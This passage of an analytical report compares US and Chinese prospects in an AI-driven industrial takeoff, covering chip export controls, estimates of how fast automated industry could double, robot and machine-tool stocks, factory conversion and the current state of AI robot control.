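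The rental rule closes what was probably the most important gap, since Chinese developers still train their best models largely on foreign hardware. BIS (2026), the office that runs export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre needs a licence if it provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals about 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries because of the risk that buyers will pass the chips on to China, though many American companies operating there are exempt.

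The controls on memory show how early warning of a restriction can let the other side delay its effect by stockpiling. The United States announced the controls in December 2024, but Chinese firms had bought so much HBM beforehand that the shortage is only now becoming severe. In a takeoff that began in 2025 and lasted a year, the controls would have done almost nothing.

Packaging is the least restricted stage. Besi, a Dutch company that makes machines that bond dies together, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. The tools for stacking more than two layers face tighter controls, so Huawei may find the first step of its plan much easier than the later ones.

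### Whether the controls work

The evidence that controls have reduced China's supply of chips is strong. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem is the ban on advanced chips and has never been money. China's share of the world's computing power has fallen since the controls began. SMIC's chips are less dense because it has to make them without EUV, and smugglers wouldn't have brought in hundreds of thousands of chips if Chinese companies could get enough legally.

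It is harder to say how much of the gap the controls caused. The AI Futures Project estimated that they make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and that those companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. These figures imply that Chinese companies bought about a sixth as much computing power, with most of the difference coming from lower spending. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even in a free market. But the controls also partly explain the low spending, since Chinese companies can't buy chips that no one is allowed to sell them.

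Critics of the controls point to what Chinese developers have achieved despite them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and China AI Dispatch argues that this is exactly what the controls were supposed to prevent. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, treats the claim as needing testing. If it is true, Chinese chips can train a large model, but the amount of computing power is still small. If Meituan's chips are about as good as Huawei's average chip this year, 50,000 of them equal some 30,000 H100s, or less than 3% of Colossus 2's computing power.

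The better objection is that controls help China's chip industry in the long run. Sanctions have given SMIC a domestic market with little foreign competition, and it can now fill its fabs while raising prices. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes industry observers who say the move to Chinese chips is irreversible whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. Chinese state media have a reason to promote this claim, but Beijing's recent behaviour fits it. Restricting chip sales may therefore give the United States an advantage now but a stronger competitor later. Controls on equipment reduce that risk, because a chipmaker gains little from extra demand if it can't get the machines to meet it.

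American permission to export is no longer enough to get chips into China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that licences granted between December 2025 and May 2026 covered that many Nvidia and AMD chips, all listed as not yet shipped. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. The 600,000 figure may be too high, since $2.4 billion of sales at $25,000 per chip is only about 100,000 chips. If it is right, those chips would have increased China's computing power by about 30% from its end-2025 level. Turning them away to protect Huawei and SMIC makes sense if takeoff is slow or still years off, but would be a serious mistake if a fast takeoff is about to begin.

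## How fast automated industry could double

Chips let a country run AI workers, but its physical output grows only as fast as it can build machines for those workers to operate. Output now takes decades to double. Two separate estimates suggest that fully automated industry could double in about a year with today's technology, though the first doubling would probably take several years. Both estimates assume AI that can do all the work.

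### From AI-directed workers to nanotechnology

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought expect an industrial explosion to have three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and finally very small machines build almost anything.

In the first stage, workers wear cameras and microphones so that AI can watch what they do and advise them as they work. AI also reorganises factories and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three rough factors:

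- Workers become about twice as productive. In studies of mostly manual jobs, the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average.
- Better management makes firms about three times as productive, which would bring the average firm close to today's best.
- The number of manual workers doubles, as people who have lost office jobs to AI move into physical work.

The product is 12, rounded down to ten because the inputs are so uncertain. Even ten looks too high, because extra workers need machines, which AI advice doesn't supply. If labour and machines matter equally, four times as much effective labour with the same machines only doubles output, and the total falls from 12 to six. Some of the best firms' advantage also comes from better equipment. But even a sixfold gain would be more than two doublings, and a country could get it from the factories and workers it already has.

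In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how quickly the number of robots could double. One starts from American manufacturers, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had made only buildings and equipment, they would have doubled their stock in about two years. Running factories day and night should roughly make up for the cost of labour and the time needed to build new plants. Better management by AI could then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

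The other method estimates how quickly a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour does $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But that price is based on spreading the cost of the factory over about ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, new factories have to pay for themselves in one year, which makes the factory part of the cost ten times as high. Adjusting for this gives a doubling time of one to two years, and cheaper design and management lower it to about one year.

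Forethought puts less weight on the second method and concludes that the first doublings would probably take a few years each. The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years, while products in high demand, such as solar panels and electric cars, have doubled about every two years.

Nanotechnology, the third stage, could be much faster because small things are quicker to build. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so Davidson and Hadshar think machines might eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison is loose because, as a commenter on Forethought's post points out, most animals eat compounds that other organisms have made, while a machine economy has to refine rock, which takes far more energy. Davidson replied that duckweed makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles in days. That shows fast growth is possible without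 ready-made food, but duckweed doesn't have to make materials such as steel, as a machine economy would.

### What an input-output table records

Davidson and Hadshar's first method covers only manufacturing. A factory also buys electricity, ore and transport, and the industries that supply them would have to double too. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes all these industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

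He starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The figures for car-making show how many cents' worth of steel, electronics and electricity go into a dollar's worth of cars. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict America's steel needs for 1950 and was right to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables cover 2017. Companion tables record the machines and buildings each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

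In an economy that reinvests everything, output has three uses. Industry uses some of it up in production, replaces worn-out equipment with some, and adds the rest to its stock of equipment:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry, and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of output, A gives the inputs an industry uses up, D the equipment it has to replace, and B the equipment it needs to have installed. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest g at which every industry can grow together. Growing at this rate requires a particular mix of industries, and any other mix leaves some capacity idle or in short supply. The doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of two) divided by g.

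A made-up economy with two industries, steel and machines, shows how this works. Labour is free, and nobody consumes anything.

- Making $100 worth of machines a year takes $50 worth of installed machines and uses up $50 worth of steel.
- Making that steel takes another $75 worth of installed machines.
- The economy therefore has $125 worth of machines and makes $100 worth more each year.
- A tenth of the installed machines wear out each year, so $12.50 goes on replacements and $87.50 is left for growth.

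The stock of machines grows at 70% a year (87.5 divided by 125). New machines immediately start making more machines, so the growth compounds continuously and the economy doubles in just under a year.

Suppose the same economy had started with $25 worth of machines in machine-making and $100 worth in steel. It could then make only $50 worth of machines a year. After replacements, its stock would grow at 30% a year, and more than half of its steel capacity would be idle. It could reach the faster rate only by building up machine-making first.

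### The doubling time with 2017 methods

Binder's calculation does the same for 398 industries. The table shows how the doubling time, in years, changes as he adds more realistic assumptions. Each row keeps the assumptions from the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Today's working hours | Round-the-clock shifts | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
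| Mining and energy need twice as much equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction takes time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume a little under half of output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Robots and computing add little because they are cheap compared with wages. Binder assumes a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000. If it worked nearly all the time at $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. A $425,000 share of a data centre could replace about 130 office workers.

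The computing estimate is very uncertain because the plausible range for matching a human brain spans four orders of magnitude. Binder wrote in August that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in his own figures it raises the doubling time at today's working hours from 1.2 years to 2.1.

The existing stock of chips could also limit the number of robots. On Binder's middle estimate, one H100 could control nearly four robots. If they did nothing else, the world's 17 million H100-equivalents could then control over 60 million robots, and China's share of about 1.5 million could control five to six million. If each robot needed ten times as much computing power, China could control only about half a million.

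Construction delays slow growth because materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. The materials arrive gradually, so they wait about half the construction time on average. The table uses assumed average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so robot crews working day and night could plausibly build faster.

Consumption makes the biggest difference. In the discussion of Forethought's post, Davidson notes that people now consume about 80% of output, and that if this continued, each doubling would take five times as long as he estimates. A one-year doubling time would become five years.

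American methods don't seem to be unusual. Using coarser data for 18 rich countries, Binder finds that industry in most of them could double in 1.0 to 1.8 years if labour were free. The United States takes 1.3 years on this data, and Germany is the slowest. China isn't among the 18, but its factories use broadly similar machines, so its maximum growth rate is probably similar.

### Why the first doubling takes several years

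These doubling times apply only once an economy has the right mix of industries. To reach the fastest-growing mix, the United States would have to raise machinery from about 1% of its output to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%. Like the made-up economy with too much steel, it would first have to build up the industries that make equipment.

Binder models this transition with 71 industries and finds that overall production would take several years to double. Machinery and metals grow quickly because they start small. Electricity grows the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and power plants need a lot of equipment relative to their output. Electricity output doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

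Converting what a country already has is of limited help. America's surplus buildings are mostly houses, shops and offices, and scrapping them for parts would save a few months at most. In the model, people's consumption also stays at today's level or higher, so much of the economy can't switch to making equipment.

The first doubling also depends less on savings than the earlier argument about authoritarian states implied. If new capacity takes six months to start working, a country that invests half its output doubles its electricity in 4.3 years, and one that invests 30% takes 5.3. Investing more than about 70% hardly helps, because the industries that make equipment can't use the extra money. The gap between the two countries widens by the second doubling, which is complete after 6.6 years with 50% investment and 8.5 years with 30%.

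The amount invested at the start matters surprisingly little too. Suppose investors build a separate automated sector from nothing. Each year they put a share f of the old economy's output into it, while the sector reinvests everything it makes. The time until it produces as much as the old economy is:

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/f)

Here k is the equipment needed per dollar of annual output. With g at 0.6 and k at 3, investing 13% of output a year, roughly the share America now spends on buildings and equipment, gives 4.5 years. Investing a tenth as much gives about eight years, and a hundredth as much gives 12. Each tenfold cut in investment adds less than four years because the sector grows tenfold by itself in that time. A country that invested twice as much as its rival would gain about a year at most.

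In this formula, the sector grows at its maximum rate from the first day, so it leaves out the shortage of machine-making capacity that slows growth in the fuller model. Neither version includes the time investors would need to believe in the opportunity and raise the money. But firms may already have built many more robots and power plants by the time AI can do all the work, which would shorten the transition.

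### What could make growth faster

Binder thinks the true maximum is higher than his main estimate, because firms designed the production methods of 2017 around human workers and human wages. With better use of existing methods, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Several changes contribute:

- Factories without people don't need offices, canteens or driver's cabs, and he is most confident about this saving.
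- Firms could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If industry doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years is less than a thousandth of the total after ten.
- They could go back to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. Steel mills of the 1940s needed many more workers, but robots would make those workers cheap.
- AI could manage ordinary plants as well as the best ones. He expects this to raise productivity by little more than 10%, because much of the gap between plants comes from prices, location and errors in measurement.

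The last figure makes Forethought's factor of three for better-run firms look very optimistic. The other gains are more plausible, but several rest on rough guesses, including an AI model's equipment estimates. Construction delays also matter more as growth speeds up, because a six-month wait is only a quarter of the doubling time when the economy doubles every two years but all of it when the economy doubles every six months.

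None of these changes requires new technology, though new technology could speed up growth further. Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. Based on past cost data, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before robots cost half as much to make and their number grows twice as fast. If that takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three will take six months each and the following three will take three months each. Robots would then multiply 512-fold in just over five years, instead of the nine years it would take if every doubling took a year. This assumes that power plants and other equipment get cheaper as quickly as robots do. If they don't, they will slow the growth of the rest of industry.

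Superintelligence might learn more than people do from each robot it builds. Davidson expects this to be a one-off gain. If AI learns ten times as much per robot, industry would reach a given doubling time with a tenth as many robots, or a little over three doublings sooner. Others in the discussion expected AI to keep learning faster than people, which would make the acceleration steeper. There is no direct evidence for either view.

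### Tasks that AI can't do

Many economists expect the tasks that AI can't do to hold back everything else. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a review of this work, describes a growth model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Growth in the model still slows, because tasks are poor substitutes for one another and human labour improves only slowly. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the opposite happens if automation advances quickly enough.

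Binder replies that when AI takes over some tasks, the workers it frees can do the ones that remain. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers, and by then someone will probably have automated those tasks too. By the same reasoning, production can grow only fivefold if people have to do a fifth of the tasks, and twofold if they have to do half.

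Those limits are optimistic because they assume that anyone can do any job. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) more realistically limits the number of workers with each skill. If the remaining task is installing chipmaking equipment, a laid-off accountant can't immediately do it. The same paper calls a task a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of doing a little more of it. But a race between countries might cover only three or four doublings, and a task that would prevent a thousandfold expansion may not prevent an eightfold one. The objection is therefore serious if robots remain poor at a large share of skilled industrial work, but fairly weak if people are still needed for only a few tasks.

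### Raw materials and slow mines

Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost do little to slow growth. Most metals are plentiful, but copper is harder to mine because the copper content of average ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that mining in an economy five times as large would need twice as much equipment per tonne of copper, though aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses.

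Oil would run out first. About half of all recoverable oil is already gone, and quadrupling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would use up most of the rest. Industry would have to switch to electricity. With round-the-clock shifts, that would raise the doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.5 using solar panels and batteries, or 1.4 using nuclear power.

A commenter on Forethought's post raises a harder problem, which is how long new mines take to open. Finding and assessing a new deposit usually takes over a decade, planning and permits take almost two years, and construction takes 2.6 years. Davidson replies that a three-year wait for a mine doesn't mean a three-year doubling time, because an economy that doubles every year can start eight times as many mines as it did three years earlier.

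That works, but it makes mines almost three times as expensive. If mining equipment takes an average of a year and a half to start producing, the economy could have used the same resources elsewhere and grown 2.8-fold in that time. On Binder's figures, the extra expense would raise the doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.1. Finding new deposits is a bigger worry. Known copper reserves would last 43 years at today's rate of use, but only about five if use doubled every year, so companies would have to start looking almost at once.

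Raw materials are thus unlikely to prevent an industrial explosion, but they could hurt one country more than another. Dysprosium, which lets magnets work at high temperatures, comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. If a rival refuses to sell it to a country, that country could face a shortage that a global estimate based only on price would miss.

### Regulation and slow adoption

Binder accepts that regulation will slow an industrial explosion, but doubts that it could stop one. If one American state bans robots, its neighbours will build them and collect the profits. If the United States gives them up and China doesn't, China will soon have a far larger industrial base.

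This argument assumes that the permissive country can get advanced AI and enough chips. For some years, most countries couldn't get either without American cooperation, so the United States and a few allies could restrain much of the world if they agreed to. Binder's point is stronger for China, which has its own models and a growing chip industry. Even if regulation only delays growth, it may delay one country more than the other. Three years of permit disputes would leave an economy that could double every year at one-eighth the size it would otherwise have reached.

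Binder makes a similar reply about slow adoption. He argues that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years before firms use it everywhere are small compared with that uncertainty. This is a good answer to doubts about whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but the delay still matters in a race that starts when AI becomes capable enough, because a country that takes three years longer to adopt it starts growing three years later. Binder also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, since firms can instruct them in ordinary language. This should shorten the delay in offices more than in factories, which still have to buy and install machines.

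### Why economists expect so much less

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was for annual American growth of 2.5%, compared with official forecasts of about 2%. Even if AI comes to outperform people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expect growth of only about 4%, a rate that would double the economy in 18 years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, economists gave the most rapid scenario a 14% chance.

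Binder replies that forecasts of slow growth amount to predicting that full automation won't happen. That explains part of the difference, because AI that is better at *many* tasks may still leave essential ones to people. The two sides also measure different things. Binder counts physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, because machines and materials would become much cheaper as robots made more of them, so a country could have ten times as many factories without its GDP rising tenfold.

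But the economists' view isn't just a misunderstanding. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that basic growth models predict accelerating growth once AI does all the work, but Epoch AI also warns that other bottlenecks, which those models leave out, may limit growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* expects an intelligence explosion and much faster technological progress, but far less growth than theorists of explosive growth predict. If that is right, a country could have superintelligent AI for years while its factories multiplied at roughly their normal speed.

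Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The objection still holds, because input-output tables can show that steel, electricity and machines would not prevent annual doubling, but not when robots will be able to do the work, whether governments will let firms build at that speed, or how much of the output people will want to consume.

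If AI can do nearly all industrial work, the first doubling of the whole economy would probably take four to seven years, and later doublings one to three years each. Doubling in a few months would require either production methods that no one has tried with robots or a large advance in technology first. The slower estimates are therefore a safer guide for comparing two countries.

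## Installed robots and automated factories as a starting point

If the first doubling of automated industry takes four to seven years, a country that begins with more machines could keep its advantage for much of the takeoff. China has about five times as many industrial robots as the United States and makes about four times as many machine tools. Most of the robots only repeat motions that an engineer has programmed, so they would add less to a takeoff than their number suggests. The industries that make robots, machine tools and cars matter more because they could start making better robots.

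### Robots in use and robots being added

An industrial robot is usually an arm with several motorised joints that welds, lifts or assembles parts on a production line. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes annual figures on them. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from September 2026, reports that the world's factories had 5 million in use at the end of 2025. Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* that 603,000 were installed in 2025, 59% of them in China. In 2024, China installed 295,000, which was also more than the rest of the world combined.

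| Country | Robots in use, end of 2024 | Installed in 2025 | Robots per 10,000 factory workers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,030,000 | 354,000 | 166 |
| Japan | 450,000 | 36,000 | 446 |
| United States | 390,000 | 38,500 | 307 |
| South Korea | 390,000 | 30,000 | 1,220 |
| Germany | 280,000 | Just under 25,000 | 449 |

China's lead in installed robots is still growing. It had about five times as many as the United States at the end of 2024, and in 2025 it installed nine times as many. By the end of 2025 China probably had about 2.3 million robots and the United States just over 400,000.

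The figures for robots in use are estimates. For every country except Japan, the IFR adds up the last 12 years of installations, assuming that each robot leaves service after exactly 12 years (Müller, 2025, *World Robotics 2025*). Low-cost robots may last less than five years, so if Chinese factories have bought many of them, China's total is too high. But even if Chinese factories had already scrapped half the robots in that total, they would still have more than two and a half times as many as American factories.

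China's lead is smaller in making robots than in using them. TechNode's *China installed nearly 300000 industrial robots in 2024* (2025) cites a New York Times report that China made a third of the world's industrial robots in 2024, passing Japan for the first time. In 2025 Chinese brands sold 195,000 robots at home, 55% of the market. Foreign suppliers are strongest in the car industry. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese firms supply only 31% of the robots in China's car plants, compared with 59% in electronics.

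The United States makes far fewer robots. None of the ten largest industrial robot companies is American, and most robots in American factories come from Japan and Germany.

At its normal pace, the robot industry is too slow to matter much in a takeoff. The IFR expects installations to reach 806,000 a year in 2029. At that rate, adding another 5 million robots would take more than six years, even if none of the old ones wore out.

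### Why China's robot density is 166 and not 567

Robot density is the number of industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. In 2025, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) put China's 2024 density at 567, the third highest in the world. In April 2026, the IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* revised the 2024 figure to 166, which ranks 22nd. The figure fell because the IFR changed its count of workers, not its count of robots.

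Michael, in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, had worked out from an earlier figure that the IFR was counting too few workers. The IFR had published a density of 470 robots per 10,000 workers for 2023, when China had 1.76 million robots, which implies about 37 million workers. That is close to an official count of manufacturing employees in "urban non-private units", a category from the command economy that excludes private companies. China's 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees across all firms, plus 18 million self-employed people. With 105 million workers, the density for 2023 falls to 167.

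Michael's 167 and the IFR's 166 are for different years, so they agree less closely than they seem to. The IFR's figure is for 2024, when China had more robots, so it implies a larger workforce, of about 122 million. The IFR therefore seems to count the self-employed as well. Without them, China's density in 2024 would be about 193, still well below America's 307.

For comparisons between countries, 166 is the best published figure. The old figures are still in use, and Grant-Chapman and colleagues use 166 in one passage and 470 in another. But China is catching up quickly. Its robot density grew by 17% in 2024, while North America's grew by 4%. If both kept growing at those rates, China would pass the United States in about 2030. Jeff Burnstein, president of the American robotics association A3, told The Robot Report that China was likely to advance quickly.

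In a race, the total number of robots matters more than the number per worker, but the number per worker indicates how much factory work people still do. China has one robot for every 60 factory workers, the United States one for every 33, and South Korea one for every eight. So although China has the most robots, it is further than the United States from running its factories without people.

### Machine tools and the parts of a robot

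Machine tools cut and shape metal. ITIF's *Mapping Industrial Strength*, a report from a Washington technology policy think tank, points out that manufacturers use them to make other machines, including robot arms and joints. An automated economy would need many more of them early on.

The United States was the largest producer of machine tools in 1981, with about 20% of the world market, but more than two-thirds of its machine-tool firms later closed. *German machine tool industry leveling off, China further dominating production* (2026), from the German industry association VDW, puts China's share of world production in 2025 at 37%. Germany had 12%, Japan 10%, the United States 9% and Italy 7%.

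The size of China's advantage depends on which part of industry one measures.

| Measure | China | United States | China's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added | 28% of world | 17% of world | 1.6 |
| Machine tools bought, 2025 | €25.2 billion | €11.1 billion | 2.3 |
| Machine tools made, 2025 | 37% of world | 9% of world | 4 |
| Robots in use, end of 2024 | 2.03 million | 390,000 | 5 |
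| Factory employees, 2023 | 105 million | 13 million | 8 |
| Robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 | 9 |

China makes about twice as many manufactured goods as the United States, by the middle estimate given at the start. Four times is a better estimate for the industries that make machines, which would limit growth in the first years of an industrial explosion.

The multiple of four compares value, and Chinese machine tools are generally cheaper, so the difference in number is probably larger. But Chinese machines are also less precise on average, and VDW's *Marktbericht 2025* (2026) describes the ones China exports as "good-enough". In 2025 China became the world's largest exporter of machine tools for the first time, with €8.6 billion of sales abroad against Germany's €7 billion. VDW's figures for China's production, purchases and exports imply that it still imports about €4 billion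 of machines, and German firms find their best prospects there in specialised technology.

The United States has few suppliers of high-quality machine tools, so it depends on imports. This matters less if its allies keep selling to it. The United States, Germany, Japan and Italy together make 38% of the world's machine tools, about the same as China. On Aris's figures, the United States, the eurozone and Japan account for about 37% of world manufacturing, well above China's share. The allies are behind only in robots. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together have about a third of the world's stock, while China has 43.5%.

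The two sides lead in different robot parts. Each joint of a robot arm needs a motor, which usually contains strong rare-earth magnets, and a reducer, a compact gearbox that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Japan leads in reducers. Nabtesco says it has about 60% of the world market for reducers used in the joints of medium and large industrial robots, and Harmonic Drive Systems is the best-known maker of the lighter kind used in small arms and humanoids. Chinese firms such as Leaderdrive sell cheaper versions. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets.

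Each side could therefore slow the other's robot production. But China has the stronger position because it already has its own reducer makers, while its rivals have very few magnet makers.

### What the installed arms could do under AI control

A robot arm is more adaptable than its daily work suggests. The IFR defines an industrial robot as reprogrammable, meaning engineers can change its motions without altering the machine, and multipurpose, meaning they can adapt it to a different job with physical changes. Better software could therefore make a welding arm move in new ways the same day. But to assemble other robots, the arm would also need a gripper in place of its welding gun, and probably cameras and force sensors. It would still be fixed in one place and would need a conveyor to bring it parts.

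Many robot arms would gain little from AI control. If an arm reliably makes the same weld every minute, a factory that keeps making the same product has little reason to change it. AI would help more with the jobs around the arm that people still do, such as loading parts, fitting cables and repairing breakdowns.

There are also too few robot arms to replace many workers. If every robot in China did the work of three people by running day and night, together they would do the work of about 6 million people, roughly 6% of China's factory employees. The same calculation gives about 9% for the United States. If the number of robots doubled every year, today's robots would make up only an eighth of the total after three years.

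AI control would also use scarce chips. On Binder's middle estimate, running China's two million existing arms with AI could take more than a third of the country's computing power. A fixed arm probably needs less computing than a humanoid, but China would still do better to leave most of its arms running their old programs.

Computer-controlled machine tools would be easier to redirect. A machine that cuts gears for cars can often cut gears for robots once it has new instructions, which AI can write. The main limits are the machine's precision and the size of part it can hold.

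Factory workers are the most flexible part of the installed base. In the first stage of the industrial explosion that Forethought describes, AI tells people what to do. A person already knows how to walk, grip and balance, so an AI that gives occasional advice needs much less computing power than one that controls a robot's every movement. This suits China, which has eight times as many factory employees as the United States but about a seventh as many AI chips.

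But China's workers have less equipment. According to ITIF, American manufacturers spent nearly five times as much per worker on machine tools as Chinese manufacturers did in 2022. Good advice raises output less when workers lack machines, so China's advantage in this stage is probably well below eightfold.

### How quickly car factories changed products in 1942

The best-known large conversion is the American car industry's in the Second World War. The government stopped civilian car production in February 1942. American factories made more than three million cars in 1941 and 139 in 1943.

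Conversion was faster when the new product had more in common with the old one. Cadillac finished its first light tank about two months after its last car. The tank used two engines and automatic transmissions from Cadillac's cars, a combination engineers had tested the year before.

Ford's bombers had much less in common with its cars, and Ford built a new factory for them at Willow Run in Michigan. Construction began in the spring of 1941, and the first complete bomber came out in September 1942. Production reached its peak rate of about one bomber an hour in 1944. This took three years, even though Ford had more experience of mass production than almost any other company.

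The war effort also needed new machine tools. American production of them rose from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942, doubling about every 13 months. The industry had unused capacity after the Depression and the government was a guaranteed customer, so this is probably close to the fastest growth that human workers could achieve. Still, it shows that an industry that makes machines can grow much faster than usual when a government prioritizes it.

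A modern electric car factory that switched to making humanoid robots would fall somewhere between Cadillac and Willow Run. Electric cars and humanoid robots share many parts, but a car has nothing like a robot's hands or its dozens of small, precise joints. A reasonable guess is that a plant could make its first robots within a few months and reach full output in one to two years, provided someone had already designed a robot worth making.

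A heavily automated factory may be harder to convert than an ordinary one. Grant-Chapman and colleagues describe a plant that the Chinese carmaker Chang'an opened in Chongqing in 2024. It uses more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles to assemble a car every 60 seconds, and each car costs 20% less than one made by traditional methods. Such plants are called "dark factories" because they could in theory run with the lights off, though even China's most automated factories still need some workers. Every arm and conveyor in a dark factory is arranged around one kind of product, so engineers would have to rebuild much of the line to make something else, whereas workers in an ordinary factory can learn a new job in days. This disadvantage would shrink if AI could teach the arms new tasks as easily as a foreman can instruct a worker.

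### How many robots the car industry could make

China builds about 30 million vehicles a year, roughly three times as many as the United States. Binder assumes $30,000 for a mass-produced robot body, which is about the price of an ordinary car, so a converted plant might make about one robot for every car it used to make.

One robot per car is a more sensible guess than an estimate based on weight, which would give 20 because a car weighs as much as 20 humanoids. The difficult parts of a robot are its joints, and a plant with enough steel for 20 robots wouldn't have enough reducers for their joints.

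If each country converted a fifth of its car industry to making robots, China could make 6 million a year and the United States 2 million. China could spare the factories more easily because it already has more car factories than it needs to meet demand. Its first year of production would be three times the number of industrial robots it has now, so its car factories matter much more than its installed robots.

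But on Binder's middle estimate, running 6 million humanoids would take all the AI chips in China, leaving none for research or office work. The United States would be short of robots instead. It has about 12 million H100-equivalents, enough to control some 45 million robots, and building that many at 2 million a year would take more than 20 years.

All this depends on Binder's very uncertain estimate of how much computing a robot needs. If a robot needs only a tenth as much, China could already control more than 50 million robots, and a chip shortage wouldn't limit it until years from now. If a robot needs ten times as much, China could hardly use its car factories for this. We would therefore know much more about how much China's industrial base matters in the 2020s if we knew how many chips a useful factory robot needs.

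### How well AI controls robots now

Robots from converted factories would be of little use without software that could do many different jobs. In February 2026 Grant-Chapman and colleagues judged that the leading Chinese humanoid makers were "years away at best from true autonomy". Companies worldwide sold an estimated 16,000 humanoids in 2025, but in many of the uses that makers advertised, a person was controlling the robot remotely. The hardware was often good enough to handle the objects, but the software needed to do so without an operator was less advanced.

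In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a new version of its AI for controlling robots. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts with a 96% success rate.

That is impressive for a general-purpose robot in a real factory but not yet good enough for most production lines. A robot that picks one part a minute and fails 4% of the time makes a mistake about every 25 minutes. If a job has ten steps and each one works 96% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about two-thirds of the time. Detecting mistakes matters almost as much as avoiding them, because the robot could then retry failed steps. If it retried each failed step once with the same chance of success, it would fail at only one step in 625 and would complete the ten-step job more than 98% of the time.

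Picking and packing is also one of the easier factory jobs. The trial doesn't show whether the same robot could fit a wiring harness or repair a jammed conveyor, and a takeoff would need robots that can do both.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had such models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That success rate would be useless in a factory, and real objects slip and bend in ways that simulations capture badly. But OpenAI sells Astra mainly for work on a computer, and some of that ability already seems to carry over to robots. This gives some support to Binder's argument that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot.

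### Who has the better control software

The United States probably has the better control software. The main reason to think so is that the newest robot software builds on general AI models, and the best Chinese models are about four months behind the best American ones. Neither of the November tests settles the question. Google DeepMind tested only its own system, and the other test, a simulation with general-purpose language models, is weak evidence about the specialised software that Chinese robot makers use.

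China has more robots that can supply training data for AI. Language models learned from text already on the internet, but nobody has a comparable collection of recordings of physical work, so developers have to collect their own. A state-backed Chinese centre encourages companies to pool theirs. Even the remotely controlled humanoids help, because each one records how a person does the task using the robot's own cameras and joints, which is very good training material. The two million industrial arms contribute much less, since an AI learns nothing new from the millionth repetition of the same weld.

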